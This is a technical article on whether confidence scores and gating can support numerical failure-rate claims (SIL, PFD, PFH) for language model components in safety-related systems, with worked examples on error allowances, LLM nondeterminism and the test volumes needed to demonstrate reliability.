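# Confidence estimates and failure-rate claims for language model components in safety-related systems

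## Failure-rate targets, language model components and confidence gates

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. In a chemical reactor, for example, it includes the circuit that measures the pressure inside and shuts the feed valve when the pressure climbs too high. The reactor's thick walls also make it safer, but they are not part of functional safety because they are not a control or protection system. Railway signalling and the electronics that brake a car are other examples of functional safety. Engineers build such systems to published standards that set numerical limits on how often a safety function may fail dangerously.

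A language model component is a language model together with its prompt, its settings and the code around it, used as one part of a larger system. It can read a technician's free-text note, which conventional safety electronics cannot do, but it also makes mistakes that nobody can list in advance. An obvious remedy is to compute a confidence score for every output and let the system act only on outputs that score high enough. Whether this can support a numerical failure-rate limit depends on what such limits mean, how software fails and what a confidence score measures.

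### How standards express risk reduction

Safety engineers estimate how often a dangerous situation would arise without protection, decide what frequency is tolerable, and assign the required reduction to one or more safety functions. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives an example. A situation that calls on the safety function, known as a demand, arises once a year, and the function fails on one demand in 200, a probability of 0.005. The hazardous event then occurs 1 × 0.005 times a year, or once in 200 years, so the function has a risk reduction factor of 200. Because the frequency of the hazardous event is the demand rate multiplied by the function's failure probability, a limit on that probability also specifies how much protection the function provides.

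That probability is the PFD, the average probability that a safety function fails when the system calls on it. Engineers use it for low-demand functions, which the system calls on less than once a year on average. A function that runs continuously, such as one that keeps a motor below a safe speed, has no separate demands to count, so engineers use the PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, first appeared in 1998 and is the basis for sector standards for process plants, machinery and cars. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with one band for PFD and another for PFH.

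| SIL | PFD (low demand) | Risk reduction factor | PFH (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | over 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | over 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | over 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | over 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

The loosest hourly figure in the table equals one dangerous failure in about 11 years of continuous running, and the strictest equals one in about 114,000 years. Some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic, according to Lundteigen, while many railway signalling functions meet it. A SIL always applies to a complete function, from sensor through logic to valve or brake, so a component inside the function can use up only part of the permitted failure rate.

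Aviation has a stricter target. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for makers of large aircraft, covers "catastrophic" failure conditions, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. Their average probability must be on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less, and no single failure may cause one. The FAA treats the number as a guideline, and a design that meets it has supplied "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance.

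For cars, ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most demanding. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the hardware target for ASIL D as 10 FIT, where one FIT is one fault in 10⁹ hours, and Texas Instruments (2020) lists the same limit for designers who use its chips. This equals 10⁻⁸ per hour, the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4 in the table. The automotive and aviation figures are not directly comparable, because the aviation figure applies to a condition of the whole aircraft, whatever combination of failures causes it, while the automotive figure covers only random hardware failures.

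### Random and systematic failure

Nobody can predict when a given part will have a random hardware failure, such as a relay contact welding shut or a stray particle flipping a bit in memory. But a manufacturer with thousands of identical parts in service can count the failures and publish a rate. No design eliminates these failures, because all electronics eventually fail, so the standards limit their frequency.

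A systematic failure comes from a fault in specification, design or software. ISO 26262, as quoted in *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), describes such a failure as related "in a deterministic way to a certain cause" that can be eliminated only by changing the design, manufacturing, procedures or documentation. Every copy of the product has the fault from the start, so replacing a worn unit with a new one does not remove it. For software, ISO 26262 covers only systematic failures, and IEC 61508 likewise addresses them with development rules that become stricter as the SIL increases.

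Some safety engineers think failure rates make no sense for software. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does not uncover the design problems that cause failures. Its example of a systematic fault is a race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly use the same variable at the same time.

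Littlewood (2000) had already answered the first half of that argument in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. The word "systematic" describes the mechanism by which a fault becomes a failure. A program that fails on one input will fail on it every time until someone repairs the program. But nobody knows when such an input will next arrive, so users see failures at unpredictable times, and probability applies to these failures as it does to relay failures. The race condition fits this account well, because the fault is always in the code but causes a failure only when the timing happens to trigger it.

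Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, define the failure rate of a deterministic program as the sum of D(x) over all x in F, where F is the set of inputs on which the program fails and D(x) is the probability that input x turns up in use. In their example, a safety monitor can go wrong only on input values of 50 or more. Small values are far more common than large ones, and the chance of a value of at least 50 is 0.9⁴⁹, about 0.0057. The fault can therefore affect at most 0.6% of inputs, however bad the code that handles those values is.

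Under this definition, the failure rate can also change greatly when the inputs change. Suppose the monitor moves to a site where the average input is 20 instead of 10. With the same kind of distribution, the chance of a value of at least 50 becomes 0.95⁴⁹, about 8%, and the ceiling on the failure rate rises fourteenfold, even though the code is the same. A software failure rate therefore applies to a program under a particular operational profile, which is the range of inputs met in use and the frequency of each kind. Littlewood makes the same point about operating systems, whose reliability can differ greatly from one site to another.

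A failure rate per hour requires some further assumptions. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) models software as a fixed mapping fed with random inputs. It assumes that failures are rare and independent of one another, and derives from this that they arrive at random intervals. Inputs that come in runs, such as a week of similar faults at one plant, would make the independence assumption less plausible.

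So software does have a failure rate, despite the objection. The objection still matters for two other reasons. A failure rate does not identify what to repair, and even a well-defined rate can be far too low for any practical test to measure.

### Why a language model's output varies

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so they seem not to be deterministic programs. Part of this variation is deliberate. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and software converts the logits into probabilities and draws one token at random. The temperature setting controls how often the software draws a token other than the highest-scoring one. With logits ℓ and temperature T, token i has probability exp(ℓᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(ℓⱼ/T) over all tokens j. If there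 were only two tokens, with logits 2 and 1, the first would be drawn 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding often gives different texts for the same request, although in theory it should give the same text every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which a large open-weight model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

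This happens because computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds long sums. The logits then differ in their last digits. When two tokens are almost tied, this difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of its output then follows from that different token.

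Swaps are rare at any single token, but many answers contain at least one. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) found that moving a small model from single requests to batches of 32 changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), all of them near-ties. Yet on a set of school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the generated answers differed somewhere between the two conditions. Such differences can also change the final result. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran greedy decoding on twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. One model's accuracy on a set of competition problems varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points in a common 16-bit number format, and did not vary in a 32-bit one.

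Littlewood remarked in 2000 that software failures are often hard to reproduce because they depend on hidden conditions, such as what other programs on the same computer are doing. On a shared model server, other customers' requests are such a condition. A failure rate can still be defined in this case. Ray and Thakkar treat a randomised program's random seed as one more input, and an engineer can treat the server's load the same way. Tests therefore have to run under the conditions of use. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching had no effect on one model with sequences of 512 tokens, but at 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 disturbed about 54% of steps. A team that tested only at 512 tokens would have wrongly concluded that its component was repeatable.

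Engineers can remove the variation. Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate speed test, the improved version of this method took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. Repeatability makes faults easier to investigate, but a component with fixed output still gives the same wrong answer to the same input every time. Improving repeatability can also coincide with lower accuracy. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained models to prefer their top token by a wider gap, which cut the share of answers that changed under batching from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

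### Confidence scores and gates

If errors remain, the system needs a way to avoid acting on them. A confidence score is a number computed for one output, for instance from token probabilities or agreement among repeated answers, and is meant to rise with the chance that the output is correct. A gate accepts the output if its score reaches a threshold and otherwise triggers a fallback, such as holding a safe state or calling an operator. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe the aim as a system that is useful where it performs well and harmless where it does not.

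Two quantities describe how a gate performs. Coverage is the share of outputs that the gate accepts, and selective risk is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. For example, a component might read repair notes and decide whether a machine may restart. When the gate rejects an output, the machine stays stopped and a supervisor reads the note. The table ranks ten invented outputs by score. The last two columns of each row give coverage and selective risk when the threshold is set at that row's score.

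| Score | Output | Right answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | restart | restart | 10% | 0 of 1 |
| 0.98 | stay stopped | stay stopped | 20% | 0 of 2 |
| 0.97 | restart | **stay stopped** | 30% | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| 0.95 | restart | restart | 40% | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| 0.93 | stay stopped | stay stopped | 50% | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.90 | restart | restart | 60% | 1 of 6 (17%) |
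| 0.84 | stay stopped | **restart** | 70% | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| 0.71 | restart | restart | 80% | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| 0.62 | restart | **stay stopped** | 90% | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| 0.55 | stay stopped | stay stopped | 100% | 3 of 10 (30%) |

Without a gate, three of the ten outputs are wrong. A threshold of 0.90 accepts six outputs, one of them wrong, so coverage is 60% and selective risk is 17%. Two of the three errors are dangerous, meaning they would lead to a hazard if the system acted on them, because they would restart a machine that should stay off. The third error, at 0.84, would only lose production time, but selective risk counts it equally whenever the gate accepts it, unless the engineer restricts the measure to dangerous errors.

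The output at 0.97 is confidently wrong, with a score as high as those of correct outputs. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 rejects two correct outputs and keeps this error, so selective risk rises. The gate rejects the error only when the threshold reaches 0.98, and it then accepts just two outputs in ten, far too few to show that the next one will be right.

A confidence score gives the failure rate only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is correct. A score of 0.99 would then mean one error in a hundred. Rudner and Toner give the example of software that looks for disease in eye scans. If it is calibrated, eight in ten of the scans it scores at 80% show disease. In the table, the average score is 0.84 and seven of the ten answers are right, which suggests overconfidence, though ten cases are too few to be sure. Models often produce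 scores that look like probabilities but aren't calibrated, because training rewards accurate outputs, and Rudner and Toner see no particular reason to trust an answer scored at 99.9% more than one scored at 95%. A model that is calibrated in the laboratory can also be poorly calibrated on inputs unlike those in the test.

Even with perfect calibration, outputs with a confidence of 0.99 would fail on one demand in a hundred, assuming that every accepted output answered a demand and every error were dangerous. That rate is the lower limit of the SIL 1 band and just misses SIL 2. A SIL 3 function must fail on fewer than one demand in a thousand, including failures caused by its sensors and valves. Can an engineer turn the score on each output into a defensible limit on how often the component fails?

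## Turning a system target into an error allowance for the component

Suppose a language model reads messages from a plant, such as maintenance notes and shift reports, and permits or blocks a machine's next action. In this invented example, it receives 60 messages an hour and gets 2% of them wrong, and one error in ten is dangerous. Because the function is in constant use, the hourly limits apply. The loosest, SIL 1, requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour. An engineer has to convert that limit into an allowed number of errors per message before choosing a confidence score.

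### Which errors are dangerous

*Reliability and Safety Analysis* (Lundteigen, 2026), a companion text from the same course, takes the definition of a dangerous failure from IEC 61511, the standard for process plants. Such a failure "impedes or disables a given safety action", while a safe failure triggers the safety action when it isn't needed. The safety action here is to block the machine, so a dangerous error is a permit issued when the message contained a reason to block. A wrong block is a safe failure that loses production time.

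The same mistake can be dangerous in another application. In Lundteigen's example, a valve's failure to close is dangerous if closing protects the plant, but safe if opening does. If the machine were a fan that clears gas from a room, wrongly blocking it would be the dangerous error. A benchmark score therefore cannot show what share of the model's errors are dangerous. Someone has to write down what counts as dangerous for this machine, then check the model's errors on the site's own messages against that definition. The definition should also cover timing, because a correct "block" cannot protect anyone if it arrives after the machine has moved.

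Some errors, such as a misspelt name in the log, have no effect on the machine. IEC 61508 puts these failures in a separate category so that manufacturers cannot count them as safe failures when they certify a product. The same rule is useful for a language model, because counting trivial errors lowers the reported share of dangerous errors without reducing their number.

### The allowance formula

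Four quantities multiply to give the rate:

dangerous failures per hour = queries per hour × error probability × share of errors that are dangerous × share of dangerous errors the gate lets through

Without a gate, the last factor is 1, and the message reader makes 60 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.12 dangerous errors an hour, or about one every eight hours. To meet the SIL 1 ceiling of 10⁻⁵ an hour, the gate may let through only 10⁻⁵ ÷ 0.12 of these errors, or one in 12,000, which means stopping about 99.992% of them. The allowance per message is 10⁻⁵ ÷ 60, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, which is one dangerous error in six million messages.

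The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Dangerous errors per hour, no gate | Allowance per message | Dangerous errors the gate must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, SIL 1 ceiling | 0.12 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 99.992% |
| Model makes a tenth as many errors | 0.012 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 99.92% |
| 6 messages an hour instead of 60 | 0.012 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.92% |
| Model may use half of the SIL 1 limit | 0.12 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 99.996% |
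| SIL 2 ceiling | 0.12 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 99.9992% |

The first row is generous because it allocates the entire limit to the model, leaving nothing for the controller and the brake. The fourth row is closer to what a designer could allocate to the model. A much more accurate model helps, but it still needs a gate that misses fewer than one dangerous error in a thousand.

The last factor has to be estimated from dangerous errors alone. Suppose a test produces 1,000 errors, 100 of them dangerous, and the gate stops 990. It has stopped 99% of all errors, but if the ten it missed were all dangerous, it has stopped only 90% of the dangerous ones. This could easily happen if the dangerous messages were the ones the model misread with the most confidence.

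Because the PFH is an average, the formula holds even if errors are clustered. If a plant repeats a message every minute and the component misreads it each time, there might be sixty errors in one hour and then none for months. The average would be the same if those errors were spread evenly over the whole period.

### Functions with rare demands

A function that has to act less than once a year is allowed to be far less reliable. Suppose that 5% of the messages in the running example, or three an hour, give a reason to block. Only these can lead to a wrong permit, so 0.12 dangerous errors an hour means that the model misses 4% of them. If such messages arrived only once a year and the model still missed 4% of them, the PFD would be 0.04. SIL 1 requires a PFD below 0.1, so the model would meet the numerical target without a gate.

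The two limits are consistent. One demand a year and a PFD of 0.1 give 0.1 dangerous failures a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is almost exactly the hourly ceiling for SIL 1. The two cases differ in the number of demands, about 26,000 a year in the running example and one a year in the other. The 4% would also be hard to defend, because a message that arrives once a year is probably unusual and the site would have few real examples on which to test the model.

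The choice of measure matters for functions in between. In *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) point out that IEC 61511 accepts either PFD or PFH for a function with more than one demand a year and gives no guidance on choosing. Their example is a valve that releases gas to a flare, with a mechanical device as backup. They hold the tolerable frequency of the hazardous event constant. At two demands a year, the valve function may have a PFD of 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band, but at 20 demands a year it may have a PFD of only 0.0005, which needs SIL 3. For the message reader, a PFD of 0.1 would permit about 2,600 dangerous failures a year, so quoting the SIL 1 band for PFD would be absurd.

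Hardware and language models also respond differently to heavier use. For a simple function without redundancy, Lundteigen and colleagues calculate the PFH as the sum of the failure rates of the sensor, controller and valve. The formula does not include the number of demands, because these parts age whether or not they are used. A language model makes errors only when it answers, so its hourly error rate doubles when the number of messages doubles. A plant that connects a second source of messages can therefore use up its error allowance even if the model stays the same.

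### How far a gate resembles a hardware diagnostic

Safety electronics already contain something like a gate. A diagnostic is an automatic check that looks for faults while the equipment is running. Its diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that it detects:

DC = λ_DD ÷ (λ_DD + λ_DU)

Here λ_DD is the hourly rate of detected dangerous failures and λ_DU the rate of undetected ones. The share of dangerous errors that a gate stops has the same place in the calculation. (This is different from the gate's own coverage.)

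One of Lundteigen's worked examples has a sensor with three detected and one undetected dangerous failure per million hours, so its diagnostic coverage is 75%. Even without diagnostics, its rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour would be below the SIL 1 ceiling. The message reader, by contrast, starts from a rate 30,000 times higher, and the gate has to provide nearly all of the reduction needed.

A component can have a high safe failure fraction and still make dangerous errors far too often. IEC 61508 uses this fraction, the share of all failures that are either safe or detected, to decide how much redundancy a design needs. In the tables that Lundteigen reproduces, the highest band begins at 99%. If the message reader's harmless errors are all wrong blocks, its safe failure fraction is 90% without a gate. A gate that stopped nine in ten dangerous errors would raise it to 99%, but the component would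 still make 0.012 dangerous errors an hour, which is 1,200 times the SIL 1 ceiling.

Engineers work out diagnostic coverage by listing the ways each part can fail and deciding whether the check would detect each one. For instance, a circuit designed to carry current at all times can detect a broken wire because the current stops. Nobody can make such a list of the ways a language model might misread a sentence. The gate also has no known correct value to compare with the output, only a score that tends to be higher for correct outputs. Its equivalent of diagnostic coverage therefore has to come from tests on messages with known answers, and demonstrating 99.992% would take a great many of them.

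Hardware diagnostics and gates also differ in timing. A welded relay stays welded, so a diagnostic has many chances to find it before the next demand. *Properly Assessing Diagnostic Credit in Safety Instrumented Functions Operating in High Demand*, from exida, a company that certifies safety products, describes the usual rule for functions with frequent demands. A designer may take full credit for a diagnostic if it runs at least 100 times as often as demands arise and shuts the equipment down when it finds a fault. exida considers the factor of 100 quite excessive and argues for partial credit at lower rates. Neither version of the rule suits a gate, because a wrong output arises at the moment of use and the gate can check it only once.

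A gate can also fail. For example, a software update might shift all the scores upwards, and the machine would keep running with no sign of a fault. According to Analog Devices, a chipmaker, the machinery standard IEC 62061 treats diagnostics as separate functions, which must either match the safety function's PFH and its protection against systematic faults or be tested every two years. For a gate, this test would mean regularly sending it outputs it should reject. That would reveal a broken gate but not a confidently wrong output, which is possible whenever the score comes from the same model as the answer.

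### Why the confidence of one output is not a failure rate

A gate works with a number for each output, while a standard sets a limit for the function over its whole life. Groß, Adler and colleagues, from the research institute Fraunhofer IESE and the car supplier Bosch, address this difference in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022). They note that safety engineers normally estimate failure probabilities at the design stage and rarely while the system is running.

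They define certainty as a lower bound on the probability that an output is correct, justified by the available evidence at a chosen confidence level. Uncertainty is one minus that bound. An uncertainty of 100% means that nobody knows whether the output is wrong, whereas a failure probability of 100% means that it certainly is. Suppose a model has read one type of message correctly in all ten tests. At 95% confidence, its uncertainty on that type is still 26%, because a model that was wrong 26% of the time would get ten in a row right about one time in twenty. The true failure rate might be close to zero, but ten tests are too few to show it.

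Most confidence scores for language models are estimates rather than bounds, so they lack even this property. They also cover all errors, not only dangerous ones. In the running example, an output of "block" cannot be a dangerous error, however low its confidence score.

To convert error probabilities for single outputs into an hourly rate, an engineer has to average them over all the outputs the gate accepts and multiply by the number accepted per hour. If the gate accepts 80% of the messages, or 48 an hour, their average probability of being a dangerous error must stay below 10⁻⁵ ÷ 48, or about 2.1 × 10⁻⁷. A single score of 0.99 contributes to this average but does not determine it. For every accepted output to meet the figure individually, the confidence threshold would have to be 0.9999998, and the scores would have to be accurate to the seventh decimal place.

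Groß and colleagues do use thresholds of this order, but in a simulation. Their example is a lorry that follows another and estimates the grip of the road under the one in front. More grip lets the leading lorry stop sooner, so the dangerous error is to underestimate the grip. In the design closest to a gate, which they call an uncertainty supervisor, the system uses the estimate if its uncertainty is below a fixed threshold and otherwise assumes the highest possible grip. They set the threshold at 10⁻⁵ when a driver is supervising and 10⁻⁶ when nobody is. With a single-threshold version of the supervisor, the average safe distance fell from 14.7 metres to 12.6.

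That result shows how well a gate would work if its uncertainty values were correct. They are correct in the simulation because it draws the estimation errors from a bell curve of known width and computes the uncertainty from the same curve, but no such curve is known for any language model. A threshold of 10⁻⁵ per output would also be too loose for the message reader. At 48 accepted outputs an hour, it would guarantee only an error rate below 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is 48 times the SIL 1 ceiling.

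Rather than making an all-or-nothing choice, their best design uses a distribution of possible grip values and picks one cautious enough to meet the threshold. This reduced the average distance to 10.6 metres, or 10.4 with a threshold that varied with supervision. A permit has no slightly more cautious version, so the message reader can only fall back to a block, though it could still use a stricter threshold for more hazardous actions. Groß and colleagues also cite a warning in ISO 26262 against dividing situations so finely that each one appears to need less protection. They leave open how uncertainties at successive moments depend on each other, which matters for a plant that sends similar messages all day.

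### Reaching a safe state in time

Rejecting an output does not by itself make the system safe. For functions with frequent demands, Lundteigen allows engineers to leave detected failures out of the PFH only if detection forces the function into a safe state. Otherwise, engineers must count them as undetected. By the same reasoning, if the machine carries on after the gate rejects an erroneous output, the error should count as if the gate had let it through.

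When a machine is standing still and waiting for permission, a safe state is easy to find because the machine can keep waiting. But when a message is supposed to stop a machine that is already moving, there is a deadline. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* explains that IEC 61508 uses the term "process safety time" for the period between a failure that could cause a hazardous event and the moment by which the protective action must be complete. Detecting the problem and reaching the safe state must together take less time than this. Machinery standards assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second, so each extra second of response adds 1.6 metres to the distance that a robot must keep from people.

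The calculation has to use the longest possible response time. Analog Devices, quoting a standard for safety networks, notes that measurements can only check whether a worst-case calculation is plausible. A language model's response time depends on the length of its answer and the load on its server, and a score based on several repeated answers takes longer still. The practical remedy is a separate timer that blocks the machine if no accepted answer has arrived by the deadline. This makes the delay safe but causes more stops. It does not help where stopping is itself dangerous, as with an aircraft engine in flight.

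The other common fallback is a person, whose mistakes can easily exceed the allowance. The gate in the running example passes nearly 0.12 dangerous errors an hour to the supervisor. If the supervisor wrongly releases the machine in one of every hundred such cases, the result is about 0.0012 dangerous failures an hour, or 120 times the SIL 1 ceiling. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm system management procedures*, a forum copy of industry guidance, requires anyone who claims that an alarm and its operator fail less than one time in ten to treat them together as a safety-related system with its own SIL. At one failure in ten, the rate would be 1,200 times the ceiling. The supervisor therefore needs an independent reason to release the machine, such as an inspection on the spot, and the plant's hazard analysis has to account for mistakes in that inspection.

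### The cost of rejection

At 80% coverage the gate rejects 12 messages an hour, or two every ten minutes. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre, gives benchmarks for how many alarms one operator can handle. The target is about one every ten minutes, about two is sub-optimal, and more is poor. According to the guidance, an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the effect. Twelve referrals an hour would therefore create two hours of work every hour. Emerson, which sells control systems, reports that three alarm-management publications give 12 alarms an hour as the long-term maximum.

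These benchmarks come from large process plants with central control rooms, and reading a short note may take much less than ten minutes. But the referrals would arrive on top of the plant's ordinary alarms. Even with no other alarms, the gate would need 90% coverage to stay at the target of six an hour. Meeting the SIL 1 allowance, however, calls for a stricter threshold, which would lower coverage.

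Averages also hide the worst periods. The IChemE Safety Centre uses the term "alarm flood" for more than ten alarms in ten minutes. If a breakdown produced 20 messages in ten minutes, and their unfamiliar wording reduced coverage to 40%, the supervisor would receive 12 referrals, which exceeds that threshold. The UK's safety regulator, HSE, expects operators to be able to respond before the situation escalates (*Why is alarm management an issue?*), and a flood makes this least likely when it is most needed. A white paper on the trade site Digital Refining says that some plants assume an unrealistic probability of operator failure, especially where alarms exceed the manageable rate.

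Most referrals would be false alarms. The model makes 1.2 errors an hour, so at least 10.8 of the 12 outputs rejected each hour are correct, and at most about one in a hundred is a dangerous error. A supervisor who sees the model's answer next to each message will learn that the model is nearly always right. Hiding the answer until the supervisor has decided would reduce its influence on the decision but slow each referral.

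If the machine stays blocked during each check, the stops have drawbacks too. IEC 61511 requires a safety function's specification to state a maximum rate of spurious trips, meaning activations without cause. Lundteigen notes that unplanned stops can create danger when a large plant shuts down and restarts. The error allowance should therefore come with a minimum acceptable coverage, agreed at the same time, because a gate that rejected every message would meet any limit on dangerous errors.

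## Working out how much testing the claim needs

In the running example, the message reader may make at most one dangerous error in six million messages. The most direct way to support that figure is to run the complete component, gate included, on messages with known answers and count the dangerous errors. A short formula gives the number of messages such a test needs.

### The failure-free test

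Suppose the component makes a dangerous error on each message with probability p, independently of all the others. The chance that it gets through n messages without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. An engineer who wants to claim, with confidence C, that the true probability is below p chooses n so that a component exactly at p would pass with a probability of only 1 − C:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

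When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, a test at 95% confidence needs about 3/p messages, and one at 99% needs about 4.6/p. A test with one failure can still support the claim at 95% confidence, but it needs about 4.7/p messages, which comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05 for n.

| Limit to demonstrate | No failures, 95% confidence | No failures, 99% confidence | One failure, 95% confidence |
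|---|---|---|---|
| PFD 0.1 (SIL 1) | 29 demands | 44 demands | 46 demands |
| PFD 10⁻² (SIL 2) | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| PFD 10⁻³ (SIL 3) | 2,995 | 4,603 | about 4,740 |
| PFD 10⁻⁴ (SIL 4) | 29,956 | 46,050 | about 47,400 |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour (SIL 1) | 34 years | 53 years | 54 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour (aviation) | 340,000 years | 530,000 years | 540,000 years |

The hourly rows are for one copy of the system running continuously. The message reader would receive about 18 million messages in 34 years, so its SIL 1 claim needs that many messages without a dangerous error, or about 28 million with one.

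The team has to choose between these two tests in advance. Suppose it plans for 18 million messages, sees one error and only then extends the test to 28 million. A component with a failure rate exactly at the limit has two chances to pass, so it passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the team rewrites the prompt after the error, it has a different component and must restart the count from zero. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) accordingly asks for measured results from "the exact system configuration being deployed".

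Good components can fail the test too. A component with half the permitted error rate would pass only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate would pass 74% of the time. The same problem arises when demands are rare. A model that misses 4% of the messages that should be blocked meets the PFD limit of 0.1, but it has only a 31% chance of catching 29 such messages in a row. A longer test that tolerates some failures is less likely to reject good components. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a formula for the length of such a test when the component's true failure probability is about half the limit. With a 5% chance of passing a bad component and a 5% chance of failing a good one, the test needs about 32/p messages, or 190 million for the running example.

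### Two arguments from 1993

Long before language models, two papers used this arithmetic to argue that testing could not establish the reliability that aircraft software needs. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, took a target of 10⁻⁹ for the probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so testing would take more than a million years to produce a failure with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, expected that fault-tolerant computers would usually be too expensive to test more than ten copies.

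They also considered whether the history of debugging could replace some of the testing. A reliability growth model plots the failure rate after each repair and extends the trend. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was removed to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

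Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what someone should believe after a test with no failures. In Bayesian statistics, the answer depends on a prior, the belief held before the test. If the prior is uniform, every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the test. After n clean trials, the weight on each value p is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging the chance of m more clean trials over these weights gives (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1), which is almost exactly one half when m equals n. For failures per hour, Littlewood and Strigini likewise find that after any period without failure, the chance of another equally long one is 50%.

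So the message reader could process 18 million messages without a dangerous error and still have only an even chance of processing the next 18 million without one. This agrees with the table. The test gives 95% confidence that the rate of dangerous errors is below 10⁻⁵ an hour, but a component at that rate would make about three in the next 34 years.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that a uniform prior is unrealistic, because developers usually know something about their software. They therefore work backwards to find a prior that would let an assessor conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that the system has an even chance of running for a million. Before any testing, one such prior already gives the system a 46% chance of lasting a million hours, and the other priors they try are at least as optimistic. The conclusion then depends almost entirely on the prior, which needs its own evidence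 from outside the test.

### Machine time is no longer the main limit

Butler and Finelli noted an exception to their argument, which is that the required test time falls if inputs arrive slowly in use but engineers can run them quickly in a test. With 0.1 seconds of testing per input, they calculated that testing would take 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, 1,900 years for one input a minute, and 16 months for one a day. They set this case aside because slow systems are not usually real-time systems and judging an answer often takes longer than producing it.

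The message reader is a slow system of this kind, with a much looser target. If each reply takes two seconds, 18 million messages take 14 months on one copy and about four days on 100 copies. Even testing to a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, which needs 180 billion messages, would take 14 months on 10,000 copies. Because software does not wear out, a hundred copies reading different messages provide the same evidence as one copy reading all of them, as long as nothing carries over from one message to the next.

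In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accepted that faster and cheaper computers had made very long tests feasible. The doubt is then about the test harness, which feeds in the inputs and records the outputs, and the oracle, which decides whether each output is right. They also objected to being credited with a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ on what anyone can demonstrate. In their view, the limit depends on the system and on the evidence a team can collect.

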